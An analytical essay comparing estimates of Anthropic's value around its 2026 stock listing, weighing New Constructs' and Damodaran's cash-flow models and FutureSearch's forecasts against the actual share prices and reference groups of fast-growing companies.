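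The research firm New Constructs asked what Anthropic would have to achieve to justify a $2 trillion valuation. It used a reverse discounted cash flow model, which works back from a price to the growth and profits needed to justify it. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Unprecedented Test Of Investor Gullibility*, lists the firm's three scenarios, all of which assume that revenue doubles in 2027.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, published a $1.48 trillion valuation of Anthropic two days after the company filed its prospectus. According to 金融界, he expected revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036, with revenue of $1.5 trillion in the best case and $200 billion in the worst.

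| Valuation | Revenue growth after 2027 | Later revenue | Operating margin | Discount rate | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Constructs, to justify the target | 56% a year | $3.5 trillion in 2035 | 10% | 9.33% | $2 trillion |
| New Constructs, slower growth | 36% a year | $1.2 trillion in 2035 | 20% | 9.33% | $1.1 trillion |
| New Constructs, lowest | 20% a year | $0.4 trillion in 2035 | 20% | 9.33% | $144 billion |
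| Damodaran | not stated | $1 trillion in 2036 | 27.5% | 9.74% | $1.48 trillion |

The 2035 revenues in the table are calculated by applying New Constructs' growth rates to revenue of $50 billion in 2026. The operating margin is the share of revenue left after running costs.

The discount rates explain little of the disagreement. New Constructs used the lower rate, which on its own would raise its values above Damodaran's. Revenue matters much more. The two lower New Constructs scenarios have the same margin and discount rate, so comparing them works like an ablation of the growth assumption. Cutting growth from 36% to 20% a year reduces the value by 87%.

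That drop is so steep partly because New Constructs subtracts $518 billion for Anthropic's commitments to buy cloud services and data centre capacity. Without this deduction, the valuation would fall 59% from the middle scenario to the lowest, from about $1.6 trillion to about $660 billion. All three valuations would then be roughly seven to eight times the company's 2035 operating profit. The fixed deduction removes about a fifth of the value in the top scenario and nearly four-fifths in the lowest.

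The commitments could reasonably be treated as debt, because Anthropic may owe the money even if customers don't come. But they also pay for the computing needed to serve those customers, so a model that deducts this expense from the profit margin and also subtracts the commitments from the company's value counts some of it twice. The amount is also uncertain. New Constructs relied on reports of a leaked prospectus, while 金融界 gives a figure of more than $600 billion. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* puts infrastructure commitments at nearly $901 billion. Subtracting that much would make the lowest scenario's value negative.

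Damodaran's margin of 27.5% would produce an operating profit of $275 billion in 2036. New Constructs' middle scenario has slightly higher revenue a year earlier but a profit of only about $235 billion. The margins differ because Damodaran and New Constructs disagree about whether Anthropic can keep charging high prices.

*Anthropic Is The Most Ridiculous IPO of 2026* (New Constructs, 2026) argues that language models are becoming commodities. It cites an index of the price of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge. The index fell from $2.04 in late May to $0.97 at the end of August. In *Chasing New Frontiers*, an analysis for the research firm Morningstar, Khan (2026) expects businesses to keep paying extra for the most capable models, as they have for other software. He thinks Anthropic's research and computing contracts will let it earn more than its cost of capital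 for the next ten years.

Falling prices support the commodity argument, but margins also depend on costs. Damodaran reports that Anthropic's quarterly computing costs fell from more than 250% of revenue to 48%. Excluding a $72 billion accounting charge, he reports an operating loss of over $8 billion for the first half of 2026, although Anthropic said it made an operating profit in the most recent quarter. A few quarters of results are not enough to establish what the margin will be in 2035.

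The valuers' past calls don't help much either. New Constructs says it called the office company WeWork the most ridiculous IPO of 2019, shortly before WeWork cancelled its offering. Damodaran says in *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (2026) that he sold his Nvidia shares in stages as the price rose and so missed some of the gains. Each is a single case the valuer chose to mention, so neither shows how often that valuer is right.

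### Which price to test against

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in its IPO. They opened 34% higher on 19 November, at $111.50 (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*), and peaked at $115 (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off*). On 24 November, the fourth day of trading, they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*).

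A company's value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Singh notes that the prospectus supported values of both $1 trillion and $1.3 trillion, depending on which shares one counts. The usual market value includes only shares already issued, while a fully diluted value adds shares that employees and others may still receive.

Faisal gives a market value of $999.5 billion at the low of $75.61, which implies about 13.2 billion issued shares. He also reports that the fully diluted value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day, which implies roughly 17.5 billion total shares. With these counts, three estimates can be compared with several possible outcomes. The lowest, $1.10 trillion, was FutureSearch's median forecast, published in June, for the first day's market value. New Constructs' middle scenario gives almost the same figure.

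| Outcome | Shares counted | Company value | Error of $1.10tn | Error of $1.48tn | Error of $2tn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, $83 | Issued | $1.10tn | 0% | +35% | +82% |
| Opening price, $111.50 | Issued | $1.47tn | −25% | 0% | +36% |
| First-day close, about $97 | Issued | $1.28tn | −14% | +16% | +56% |
| Close on 24 November, $81.91 | Issued | $1.08tn | +2% | +37% | +85% |
| Offer price, $83 | Fully diluted | $1.45tn | −24% | +2% | +38% |
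| Opening price, $111.50 | Fully diluted | $1.95tn | −44% | −24% | +3% |

Each of the three estimates is the most accurate in at least one row, so someone who chose the outcome after seeing the prices could make any of them look best. FutureSearch's is best against the offer price with issued shares, Damodaran's is best against the same price with diluted shares, and the backers' $2 trillion is best against the diluted value at the opening. At the first-day close, FutureSearch has a smaller percentage error than Damodaran but a larger logarithmic error, at 0.152 against 0.145.

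New Constructs' lowest scenario is between 87% and 93% too low in every row. But the firm offered it as what the shares would be worth if growth slowed, and a high price does not contradict its argument that investors were about to pay too much. Damodaran had argued before the listing that investors would price Anthropic on measures such as its run rate instead of valuing it, so a gap between his estimate and the price need not count against him. The whole market also moved after he published his valuation. He reports that the Nasdaq index fell by nearly 6% in one day in early November.

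FutureSearch's *Anthropic IPO Valuation Forecast After the $30B Run Rate Announcement* (April 2026) gave only a 10% chance that the company would be worth more than $1.04 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. It was worth $1.28 trillion. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will see such a result one time in ten, so this is weak evidence that the forecast was overconfident. Anthropic's run rate had also risen from $30 billion to $47 billion by June, when FutureSearch raised its median to $1.10 trillion. The June forecast drew on more information and had a shorter horizon, so differences in accuracy between it and estimates from other months partly reflect when each was made.

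### Waiting for later results

FutureSearch has also forecast Anthropic's value 90 days after the listing. Its median forecast is $1.16 trillion, with a 50% chance that the value falls between $975 billion and $1.4 trillion. The outcome will not be known until 17 February 2027. By then some early investors and employees may be free to sell shares they had agreed to hold, and FutureSearch expects those sales to limit any rise.

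None of these prices can test a claim about earnings ten years ahead. At a discount rate of 9.74%, a company worth $1.48 trillion today must be worth about $3.7 trillion in 2036 if it pays shareholders nothing before then. A price in November 2026 measures what buyers expected then. That price could match Damodaran's estimate even if Anthropic never earns close to $275 billion a year, or fall far below an estimate that later proves right.

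Company accounts will provide earlier but partial evidence. All three New Constructs scenarios assume the same growth in 2027, so that year's results cannot show which is most accurate. Starting again from revenue of $50 billion in 2026, they imply 2028 revenue of about $156 billion, $136 billion and $120 billion. The forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in the Reuters report exceeds all three. The 2028 accounts should show which revenue path has been closest so far. But the valuations also differ because the scenarios assume different margins in the 2030s, and the actual margins will still be unknown.

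Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, doubts that such long forecasts are worth making, and gives his own valuation as under $1 billion without building a model. He contrasts these forecasts with private equity, where a buyer sets a business plan, a holding period and a target return, and can later compare the result with the plan. He jokes that the difference between valuations of $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion probably depends on whether perpetual growth is 3% or 3.5%. At Damodaran's discount rate, that change would add at most 8%, so it could not produce that gap. His broader point, that the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics, still fits the differences between these valuations well.

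### Looking for a larger reference group

SpaceX listed in June 2026 at $1.77 trillion. Damodaran describes it as the first of the leading AI product companies to go public, and counts only a handful of other listed companies, such as Palantir, that have made AI central to what they sell. OpenAI had not listed by the end of November, so SpaceX and Anthropic are the only two recent listings of this kind. A random ranking of two companies would be correct half the time, and even once OpenAI lists, a random ranking of all three would be correct one time in six.

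A larger sample could include every technology company that has listed in the United States since 1980. Jay Ritter, Kim's co-author, keeps records of these listings, which number in the thousands. That is enough to estimate how often shares rise on the first day and how widely returns vary over the next few years. The records also include companies that later failed, which limits survivorship bias.

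But most of these companies were tiny compared with Anthropic. In Ritter's figures, companies with low sales when they listed did much worse than the market over the next three years, while those with high sales came closer to matching it. An average over all listings would therefore probably be too pessimistic for a company with Anthropic's revenue. Restricting the group to large companies would reduce that bias but leave far fewer cases. Hundreds of the listings also date from 1999 and 2000, so many of the outcomes reflect the same boom and crash.

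The other option is to look at companies that grew quickly from similar revenue, which helps check the assumption on which the valuations differ most. Revenue would have to grow about 35% a year to go from $50 billion to Damodaran's $1 trillion in ten years. Amazon's revenue rose from $61 billion in 2012 to $514 billion in 2022, or about 24% a year, and no company had yet reported annual revenue of $1 trillion. These figures give some reason to think that $1 trillion by 2036 is optimistic.

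Cape Fear Advisors used this approach to estimate what a buyer at a $2 trillion valuation would earn over ten years. It assumed that after 2027 Anthropic would grow at the fastest ten-year pace that Alphabet had achieved from revenue of $60 billion. If the third-quarter slowdown continues, revenue in 2027 will be about $82 billion and the buyer will earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% on a Treasury bond. If 2027 revenue is instead about $193 billion, the same growth afterward will give the buyer 11.4% to 13.9% a year.

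But choosing companies because they went on to grow quickly causes survivorship bias. Enron reported revenue of $40 billion in 1999 and $101 billion in 2000, then went bankrupt in 2001, so a list of firms that kept growing would omit it. A fairer group would include every company that reached a similar revenue after similarly rapid growth, whatever happened next. Few would qualify, because most companies take many years to reach $50 billion and Anthropic's revenue had been $4.6 billion the year before. That earlier growth is also the best argument against relying on such a group, because a forecaster who used one at the end of 2025 would almost certainly have put Anthropic's 2026 revenue far too low.
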